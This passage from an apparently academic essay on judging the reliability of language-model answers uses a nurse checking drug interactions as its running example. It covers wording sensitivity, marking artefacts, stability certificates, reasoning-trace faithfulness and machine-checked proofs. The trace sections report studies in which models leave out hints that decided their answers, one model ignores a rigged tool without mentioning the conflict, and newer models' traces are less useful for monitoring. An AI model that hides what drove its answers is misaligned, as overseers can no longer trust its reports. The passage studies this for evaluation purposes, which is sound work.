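Results for more recent models are mixed, partly because researchers have changed different things. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, rewrote questions from six multiple-choice tests. Under the least favourable of three styles of paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.38 points on average, but GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. Typing errors, odd spacing and similar damage to individual words lowered scores more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

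Romanou and colleagues warn that the paraphrases may have been too easy, because a language model wrote them and may have tidied the questions into the kind of language other models handle best. The same warning applies to both studies by Faghih's team. A nurse typing with one hand at the end of a shift won't produce such polished wording, so the nurse's real accessibility could well be lower than 0.6.

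Small average losses also don't show how many individual answers changed. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna that returns a probability for each permitted answer. The model always made the same decision when they repeated a request exactly. When they reversed the order of the permitted answers, it changed 23% of its decisions about how to classify a row of data, nearly always to the option now listed first. Testing stability only by repeating requests would have missed these changes.

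Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the tables, for example as sentences instead of lists of values. For every model, about a third or more of the classifications changed under at least one such rewrite, though overall performance often barely changed. For GPT-6 Luna, the share includes changes due to random sampling. The models were classifying tabular data rather than answering questions in ordinary prose, but the results show that a current model can always give the same answer to the same input and still change its answer when the input is presented differently.

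A deliberate search finds more failures than random paraphrasing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to find rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model answer wrongly. More capable models erred less often on any one paraphrase, but the program could still find wordings they answered wrongly. These wordings matter to a hospital if somebody might try to trick the model. For nurses who aren't trying to trick it, what matters is how often they happen to use a bad wording, rather than whether one exists.

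### How much is due to the marking

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had blamed models for faults in the marking. Many earlier studies looked for an answer in an exact format, or compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options. If changed instructions led a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a rigid marking program could count a right answer as wrong.

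Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. With the older marking methods, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates on one science test, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The models' rankings also became much more stable.

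Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related fault by training an English and a Spanish model on the same material, one in the original and the other in translation. The usual method of marking, by probabilities, put the English model 5.3 points ahead on a set of science questions. When the two models wrote out their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The usual method had partly measured how familiar each model was with the exact words of the listed answers, and the researchers found the same sensitivity in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. They propose scoring each option by its most favourable paraphrase. This is a good way to find out whether a model has learned a fact, but it will overstate how often someone who asks in one wording gets the right answer.

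These criticisms weaken some of the evidence about wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and gave them to 34 models. Rankings stayed fairly stable, but scores fell. However, the marking relied on the single most probable next word or symbol, a method close to those that Hua and colleagues criticize. Six models had nearly identical scores of about 24%, as if the marking had recorded the same option for them every time.

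The studies by Faghih's team, in which results changed with the wording, are harder to dismiss. Their models mostly wrote free answers instead of choosing from a list. For the factual questions in July, four language models marked each answer using the same instructions, and a mark counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both of OpenAI's. For the mathematics problems, a program checked whether the final values were equal, so the marking didn't depend on a judge's taste.

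Loose paraphrasing explains a little of the remaining sensitivity to wording. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to confirm that each rewritten GSM8K problem meant the same as the original, the share of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. For the smallest Qwen-3 model, it was 17.7% before and 18.8% after. So weak models really are sensitive to wording, but much of the apparent sensitivity of strong models on easy mathematics may come from bad paraphrases.

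The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* also supports the later studies more than the paper's conclusion suggests. People marked answers to 300 questions, each asked through all 12 templates. Whether the model was right depended on the template for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of the hardest science questions. Every template led to the same mark on the other 73%, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates matter little, but 27% is a large share for someone who has only one question to ask.

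When language models are used as judges, their verdicts also depend on wording. According to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrasing a judge's instructions can change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it judges. The judges varied more than human annotators did. Combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions helped considerably. If an evaluator uses a single judge with a single set of instructions, wording may still affect the results through the marking.

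The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When answers are marked well, average scores are usually steady across wordings, as Hua and colleagues say. But the answer to a single question can still be right under one wording and wrong under another, as Faghih's team found, and the nurse's belief rests on one such answer.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Accessibility requires an answer key, but staff also ask for advice on questions that have none, such as whether to call the pharmacist or the prescribing doctor first about a possible drug interaction. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a "reliance certificate" for these cases. It grades a single recommendation by how far the evaluator can vary the question before the model's recommendation changes.

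There are four tiers of tests, which the table applies to an invented recommendation to call the pharmacist first.

| Tier | What the evaluator varies | Example | Grade if the recommendation first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, but repeats the question ten times | "Should I call the pharmacist or the doctor first?" | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording or the order of the options | "Which would be the worse one to call first?" | No Warrant |
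| 2 | The situation, by making it more specific | "And at three in the morning?" | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The situation, by making it broader or moving to a related one | "And in a care home?" | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes every test gets Strong Warrant. It fails a tier if it reverses even once, and doing well on a later tier can't make up for that. The grades give practical guidance. For instance, if the model's answer is "the doctor" at three in the morning, the nurse should consider the time of day before following the advice.

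Vardi and Sedoc look for patterns that sensible grades ought to show, because they can't compare the grades with the truth. They wrote 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and graded seven models' recommendations. About 21 people answered each question independently. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation earned a higher grade, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. For the smallest Llama model, the correlation was only 0.15. That model received No Warrant on 81 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, received it on 25.

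Another test used 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed, ten for each grade. Questions with higher intended grades received higher grades on average for all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant for five. Between 30% and 60% of questions received exactly the intended grade, compared with the 25% expected if the labels were shuffled. Experts had named a better option for 30 of the questions, and on these, every recommendation that earned more than No Warrant agreed with the experts. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and experts may have chosen questions on which the better option is well known.

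The certificate does detect instability that models' stated confidence misses. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Both reversed their recommendation when Vardi and Sedoc repeated or reworded the question.

Human agreement is a doubtful standard, however. People split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact per unit of energy, but the evidence is unlikely to be so evenly balanced. If a model answers "coal" in every variation, it shouldn't get a lower grade because people disagree.

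Because a single reversal fails a tier, the grade also depends on the number of tests, which is about thirty in the full procedure. A model that gave a stray answer 2% of the time, whatever the question, would reverse at least once in 45% of certificates. Vardi and Sedoc therefore record how many tests the model failed at each tier as well as the grade, and a careful user should look at both.

### Steady answers can be wrong

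Vardi and Sedoc took their idea partly from philosophers who require beliefs to be safe, meaning that they stay true in similar situations. But the certificate checks only that a recommendation stays the same. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could therefore earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends.

Suppose the nurse's model outputs "safe" for every rare pair it doesn't look up. It gives that answer for every wording and every repetition of the question, so it passes any test of stability, but it is right about only 6 of 80 pairs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a similar failure, the "self-consistent error", in which a model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in all 15 random samples.

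To calculate how informative agreement is, suppose the nurse asks a yes-or-no question in five independently chosen wordings and gets five matching answers.

| Accessibility of the question | Chance that all five answers match | Chance that matching answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | Almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 8.8% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 8.8% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 59% | Almost 0% |

Five matching answers suggest that the accessibility is either very high or very low. To tell which, the nurse needs some other reason to think the model is usually right about questions like this one. The nurse has a strong reason for common pairs, where the model is right 94% of the time. For rare pairs without a lookup, matching answers should make the nurse more suspicious.

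Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the model says "safe" in six wordings and "unsafe" in four, it is right in either 60% or 40% of those ten. Both figures are below 85%, so the model falls short whether or not the drugs are safe. Asking a question in several wordings can therefore show that a process is unreliable even without an answer key, but it can't show that a process is reliable.

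Researchers with an answer key sometimes report stability separately from correctness. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether language models give the same verdicts when their instructions change. Its score deliberately measures only stability, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdicts both times gets a perfect 1.0. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates pairs of wordings that a model gets right both times from pairs that merely get the same mark, right or wrong. When the evaluators added irrelevant information to logic problems, GPT-5 Mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of them and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Average accuracy barely changed, though nearly three problems in ten had a different outcome. For a process reliabilist, the share right in both versions is the useful figure, since consistently producing a false belief doesn't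 make a process reliable.

### Whose wording it is

On Goldman's definition of a process, the nurse's wording could be either an input or part of the procedure. If the process begins when the nurse decides how to ask, its type is something like "asking about this pair in one's own words and believing the answer", and its reliability depends on the wordings the nurse might have used. If the wording is instead a fixed condition, like the light in which someone sees a tree, the type is "believing the answer to this exact sentence". With random sampling off, that type is usually either 100% or 0% reliable, so a nurse who happened to use one of the six successful sentences would be justified by luck.

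In Lyons's example, someone multiplies 2 by 2 by adding them and gets the right answer by coincidence. A wording that happens to work for one pair of drugs deserves no more credit than that method. But if a wording worked for pairs in general, perhaps because the word "interaction" reliably leads the model to consult its database, an evaluator could treat questions containing that word as a separate type, define that type in advance and test it on new pairs.

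Wording can easily have such an effect on tools. In the October study by Faghih and colleagues, the typical model made the right software call in some wordings but not others for about 24% of requests. This may be what happened with the nurse's question. If the model consulted its database in six of the ten wordings but not in the other four, the usual rates for rare pairs would predict

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 7.5% = 57%,

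which is close to the 60% observed. The log shows that the model did look up the nurse's pair, so 90% would then be the better figure, because the wording would already have had its effect. But if the model consulted the database in all ten wordings and still got four answers wrong, the lookup doesn't protect this question, and the nurse should worry about the 60%. The evaluator can find out by reading ten log entries.

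An evaluation should test whoever controls the wording. If nurses type freely, the evaluator should collect nurses' own questions, including abbreviations and typing errors, instead of generating paraphrases. Reliability may then differ between nurses even when the model and inquiry are the same. If one nurse's habits lead to a successful wording 90% of the time and another's only 30%, those percentages are the reliability of each nurse's process, while the average over both is 60%. Faghih and colleagues point out that people's wordings vary with their dialect, culture and command of the language. An overall figure could therefore hide poor performance for nurses who trained in another language, much as average accuracy hid the errors of face-analysis systems on darker-skinned women.

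If the hospital instead gives nurses a form with two boxes for the drug names, the software supplies the rest of the sentence. The wording is then fixed, so the evaluator can test that one sentence on many pairs of drugs without testing the nurses' phrasing. The hospital should choose the sentence using one set of pairs and measure the accuracy of the answers on another, since the best of ten sentences on a small test may have scored highest by luck.

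The model can also do the rewording itself. In July, Faghih and colleagues had seven models write several paraphrases of each question before answering it, and six of the models then got more questions right. With GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% of questions to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined far fewer questions. The share of its answers that were right fell from 19% to 15%. A nurse who believed every answer would have gained a few true beliefs from the paraphrasing and many more false ones.

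## Measuring by reasoning trace

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often read those steps or a summary of them. A trace might read "both drugs slow the heart, so together they could slow it too much", followed by the answer "unsafe". If traces show how a model reached its answers, an evaluator could sort the answers by method instead of by subject or wording, which is close to what a reliabilist wants. But a model can write a sensible explanation of an answer it reached some other way.

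### Computation and report

A trace can be part of the computation that produces the answer, like the figures someone writes down during long multiplication, which can be useful without explaining anything. It can also be a report on that computation, like the person's later explanation to a teacher, which can be false even if the answer is right.

Researchers check whether a trace is part of the computation by interfering with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023:

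- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the trace.
- Insert a mistake into the trace. The answer should change if the model is using that step, although a model that spots the mistake and corrects it will also keep its answer.
- Paraphrase the trace. If this changes the answer, the model was relying on something other than what the words mean.
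- Replace the trace with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the trace wasn't doing much.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the results varied a lot between tasks, so an evaluator can't test a model on mathematics and assume that its traces matter equally for drug questions.

A trace that passes all four tests may still leave out what decided the answer. It is faithful only if it states what led the model to that answer, and we can use traces to sort answers by how the model reached them only if the traces are faithful. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on what is in their traces but leave it out when a user later asks for an explanation.

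The log of the nurse's model is a different kind of evidence, because the software around the model records the database request and what came back, whatever the model writes about it. But the log doesn't show that the answer depended on the lookup. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The testers rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log would correctly show that the model called the tool, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the answer came from the tool.

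The model was right in that example because it ignored the tool, but with a good database, ignoring the tool would more often make the answer wrong. The 90% figure for rare pairs with a lookup includes any answers where the model ignored what it found. The hospital can pick those answers out by comparing each answer with the database entry in the log.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers must already know something about what influenced the answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the trace mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

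Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer. One hint only changed the order of the options, which a trace can hardly be expected to mention, so the main results cover the 10,276 changed answers from the other five.

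Young judged the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 classified each trace by whether its reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched each trace for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and passed the trace to a panel of three models only if the search found none.

| What the hint told the model | Faithful, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, judged by word search and panel |
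|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The biggest disagreement is about experts. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own work. That passes a word search but doesn't reveal that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The choice of judge also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by word search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. The stricter standard is the relevant one for sorting answers by method.

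Faithfulness is a success rate, so it has its own generality problem. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models' overall rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with hardly any relation to size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was faithful 84.9% of the time overall but only 16.7% of the time when the hint concerned its own earlier answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports another source of variation. Someone who reads that a model's traces are "85% faithful" still needs to know which influences that figure covers.

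Models may report helpful hints less often than misleading ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A nurse who types "I think these two are fine together" is also giving a hint, often a correct one, and Young's rates may not apply to it because they come entirely from misleading hints. Tests with planted hints also can't show how often traces mention influences that nobody thought to plant.

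Users also may not see the text that mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that hints had changed. The hint was mentioned only in the trace in 55.4% of the responses, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining third or so. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what appears to be a summary instead of the trace. An evaluator with access to the full trace may therefore know much more than the nurse does.

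The traces of the newest models may show less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding includes a percentage comparable to Young's, but both suggest that more of the process now happens outside the trace.

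### Reading internal activity

One alternative is to look inside the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes applied before the model had written any of its trace did as well as another model that read the whole trace. Probes applied afterwards did better. At least in these tests, much of the information about whether a hint would change the answer was in the model's internal activity before the visible reasoning began.

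A probe answers one question that somebody chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead translate internal activity into ordinary text. At each word, a model's state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, called an activation. One language model turns the activation h into a description, and a second uses only the description to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making

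‖h − ĥ‖²

small on average. The idea is that a description from which the second model can rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

Editing the descriptions provides some evidence that they mean what they appear to mean. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the description suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited description back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

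In the arithmetic test, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate technique for tracing influences inside the model supported this. Nobody could have learned this from the log. For the nurse's model, such a readout might distinguish an answer copied from the database from one the model had settled on beforehand, even when the two answers are the same.

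But the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the version built for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs over several words.

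The post also describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and rather old model. One translator began with deliberately false descriptions and another with normal ones. After training, the first accounted for 68% of the variation in activations and the second for 70%, although 99.3% of the first translator's claims were implausible. Apparently a few correct fragments, such as the last word of the text, are enough to rebuild most of the activation. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are true. The Opus figures suggest that larger models may do better.

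A reliabilist faces a further difficulty, because the 64%, 28% and 24% concern claims about the text in front of the model, which anyone can check. The hospital would want the success rate for claims about how the model reached its answer, which are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check such claims indirectly, for example by making a situation look less like a test and seeing whether the descriptions mention testing less often.

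Other tools are developing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to identify the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, track such concepts at each word of a trace and train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

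### Grading the steps

Even if a trace faithfully describes how the model reasoned, the answer is only as good as that reasoning. Goldman requires reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. Each step in a trace takes earlier steps as premises, so an evaluator can apply this standard to each step.

Small error rates add up. If 20 steps must all be right, and each is right 98% of the time independently of the others, the whole chain is right

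0.98²⁰ = 67%

of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Steps that recall a fact, such as which enzyme breaks down a drug, have no earlier step to blame, so they have to be reliable outright. If an argument needs two such facts and the model gets each right 80% of the time, independently, both premises are true only 64% of the time, however good the reasoning that follows.

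Real steps aren't independent, though. A model that misreads the question in its first line will probably get many later lines wrong, and a harder question can make mistakes more likely at every step. Suppose 90% of 20-step traces contain no mistakes, while in the other 10% each step is right only 80% of the time. On average, 98% of steps are still right, but about 90% of traces are right throughout, instead of the 67% expected if steps were independent. With that average, the share of flawless traces could be anywhere from 60%, if no trace contains more than one mistake, to 98%, if every step is wrong in 2% of traces and the rest contain no mistakes.

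An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often each step is right when all the steps before it are right. Multiplying these rates gives the exact share of flawless traces. The rates measure what Goldman calls conditional reliability, and they differ from the share of all steps that are right, which is easier to collect.

Models can also correct their own mistakes. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake, and each later step has a 20% chance of correcting it. Then 91% of traces end on the right track, although only 67% are free of mistakes. More than a quarter of the right answers would come from traces that contain a mistake.

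Real traces seem to show something similar. Palod and colleagues, summarizing several recent studies, describe the correlation between a correct trace and a correct answer as loose. It is bound to be loose on yes-or-no questions, because even a worthless argument has a good chance of reaching the right answer. For a reliabilist, the kind of mistake in the trace matters. If the model reliably catches its own errors, a corrected one does no more harm than a crossed-out line in someone's arithmetic. But an answer that is right only because two errors happened to cancel out counts as a lucky guess.

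An evaluator who grades only final answers can't distinguish these cases. Lightman and colleagues, whose work Young cites, found that checking each step worked better than checking only the result when supervising models on mathematics. Checking each step also takes more work, because someone or something has to judge every line. Proof checkers can do this for formal mathematics, but few questions on a hospital ward come in a form they can check.

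A correct step may still play no part in the argument. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) tests for this by replacing a term in one premise with an invented word and checking whether the steps that supposedly depend on that premise change too. The method is easy to get wrong. An early version used its invented words inconsistently, which broke the argument. This error explains why Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to point out a broken argument instead of completing it. With the error fixed, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the renamed premises. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, the audit scored at least 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a simple comparison of the texts before and after the change scored 0.87.

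Steps can depend on their premises in a stronger sense if software carries them out. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a small program, and running the program produces the answer. This guarantees that the written steps after the translation are faithful to how the answer was produced. But the method only works for questions that a model can turn into code, and the model can still translate the question incorrectly.

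### Can the trace fix the type?

Defining the process type by the exact reasoning trace runs into Goldman's worry about types with only one instance, because hardly any two long traces are identical. Someone might propose this definition as a solution to the generality problem, because the trace belongs to one answer and describes how the model arrived at it.

A usable type needs features that many traces share, and the evaluator has to choose them before grading the answers. One such feature is whether the model considered several plausible answers before choosing, which made a large difference in the computer-security example from Fedorova and colleagues. The text of a trace can help predict errors without anyone having shown that the trace is faithful, just as a cough can help a doctor predict an illness without being a report on it. But the type is then "answers that follow text of this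 sort", and its success rate may change if the developer trains the model to write differently, even if the model still solves problems as before.

Features that look like careful thought, such as checking a result twice, may be poor choices for describing the type, because training can make them more common without making them a sign that the answer is right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The description should also include whether the model writes a trace at all. When Faghih and colleagues switched on thinking in Qwen3 models, the share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

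The nurse's model shows what can go wrong when an evaluator assumes a trace is accurate. Suppose its traces mention consulting the database for 60 of the 100 rare pairs, but the log shows lookups for only 20 of those 60. The 20 real lookups produced 18 right answers, and the other 40 cases, at the usual rate of 7.5%, produced three. So the type "trace mentions a lookup" is right in 21 of 60 cases, or 35%, compared with 90% for "log shows a lookup". An evaluator who defined the type by the trace and measured its accuracy would find the 35%, but a nurse who read the trace and remembered that lookups are 90% reliable would greatly overestimate the answer's reliability.

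### People who read the trace

A nurse who reads only the answer can accept or reject it, while one who reads the trace can also follow the argument, question a premise or notice that the trace mixes up two drugs with similar names. Under Lyons's rule, reading the trace is a different algorithm and so a different process type. On Goldman's account, the process then also includes the nurse's own reasoning, which has to be conditionally reliable. However, most of the premises come from the model, so a nurse who can't check them is still relying on the model for their truth.

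Experiments can test how reading a trace affects people's judgement. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong, and paid them for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Each group of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
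|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The answer and its trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. People therefore judged somewhat better with the trace than without it, although with about 200 judgements in each group, chance could account for a difference of six or seven points in accuracy. The paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct is stronger than these results support.

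A better reason for concern is that when people found the trace helpful, they were much readier to believe the answer and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

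The improvement would help the nurse only a little. If the model were right about 24% of rare pairs, and nurses accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, 26% of the beliefs they formed from the answer alone would be true, compared with 30% of those they formed with the trace.

Reading the trace can also lead people to make less use of their own knowledge. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, participants knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and they knew that the AI didn't. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version of it, and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 points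 with the short version, and 15.0 points with the long one. A nurse who knows that a patient has failing kidneys, and hasn't told the model, is in the same position as these managers.

In a more encouraging test, *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The study is too small to show that explanations generally help, and people's accuracy will also rise if they simply agree more often with a model that is mostly right. To find out whether people are responding to the reasoning or to how it sounds, an evaluator could vary the correctness of a trace and the confidence of its tone, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does.

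The hospital should therefore test nurses with the same display they will use on the ward, and include wrong answers with persuasive traces. It might also show them sources instead of a trace. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources made them rely less on wrong ones. For a rare pair, the source could be the database entry, which a nurse can compare with the model's answer in a few seconds.

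## Counting outside checks and human review in the process

If a nurse believes the model's answer only when it agrees with the drug database, the process type becomes "believing answers that passed the comparison", and its success rate can be very different from the model's own. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) takes this view of AI in science. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist. Scientists can still rely on such models if they use what they already know about the subject to filter or qualify the output. Rathkopf therefore judges the whole workflow rather than the model, and adds that these workflows are possible only where people already know a good deal.

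A check is part of the process if its failure would have stopped the nurse from believing the answer. A pharmacist who must approve the answer first is part of the process, but one who reads the log the next morning is not, because that review did not help produce the nurse's belief. A lookup that the model makes before answering shapes the answer instead of filtering it, so any view that includes the source in the process also includes the lookup.

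### The arithmetic of checking

Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that pass the check, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. The share of passed answers that are right is then

*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Iizuka's formula for a listener's filter assumes that the filter accepts right answers as reliably as it rejects wrong ones. The table applies the general formula, which doesn't need that assumption, to 1,000 answers about rare pairs, 240 of which are right.

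| Share of wrong answers that pass | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 240 of 240 | 760 of 760 | 24% |
| 95% | 228 of 240 | 722 of 760 | 24% |
| 40% | 228 of 240 | 304 of 760 | 43% |
| 10% | 228 of 240 | 76 of 760 | 75% |
| 5% | 228 of 240 | 38 of 760 | 86% |

A check that stops 90% of wrong answers does about as well as the careful nurse did, and a quarter of the answers it passes are still wrong. If the check shares some of the model's errors and so passes 40% of wrong answers, most of the answers it passes are wrong. To reach the 85% threshold, a check has to stop about 95% of wrong answers.

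Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *s*/*f*, the share of right answers the check passes divided by the share of wrong answers it passes. For rare pairs, the odds start at 24 to 76. A check that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies these odds by 9.5, raising them to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second check of the same quality would raise the figure to 97%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it passed every answer that the first check had passed, the figure would stay at 75%.

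When the same check is applied to common pairs, 99% of the answers that pass are right. The type "answers that a pharmacist approved" is therefore still too broad, as "the model's answers" was.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best checks. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem was, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller, closed part of that space within itself. Claude found a transformation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed a machine check, as Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

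The formal version is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks, each stricter than the one before:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that has the final say, accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and whatever the file imports. Blue check marks then appear beside the theorem.
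2. The user asks for a list of every axiom the proof depends on. It should contain only Lean's three standard ones. If someone left a gap anywhere in the proof, the gap shows up here as an extra axiom.
3. Another program replays the stored proofs through the kernel, in case some piece of code added a theorem without having it checked.
4. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A program called comparator builds the proof where it can't interfere with anything else, replays it, and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in that file.

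Lean's guide recommends the last step for proofs that might be designed to deceive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

None of these steps depends on who or what wrote the proof. Suppose only one in a thousand of a model's attempted proofs is valid, and the checks let through one invalid proof in a million. Out of a billion attempts, a million valid proofs pass along with about a thousand invalid ones, so 99.9% of the proofs that pass are valid. A perfect prover would raise that share by only a tenth of a percentage point.

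The length of a machine-checked proof hardly matters. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents wrote out a proof of that theorem in Lean in a little under two weeks. The proof is about 13 million lines long, by Anthropic's count, and nobody is going to read it all. But it uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Lean's main library.

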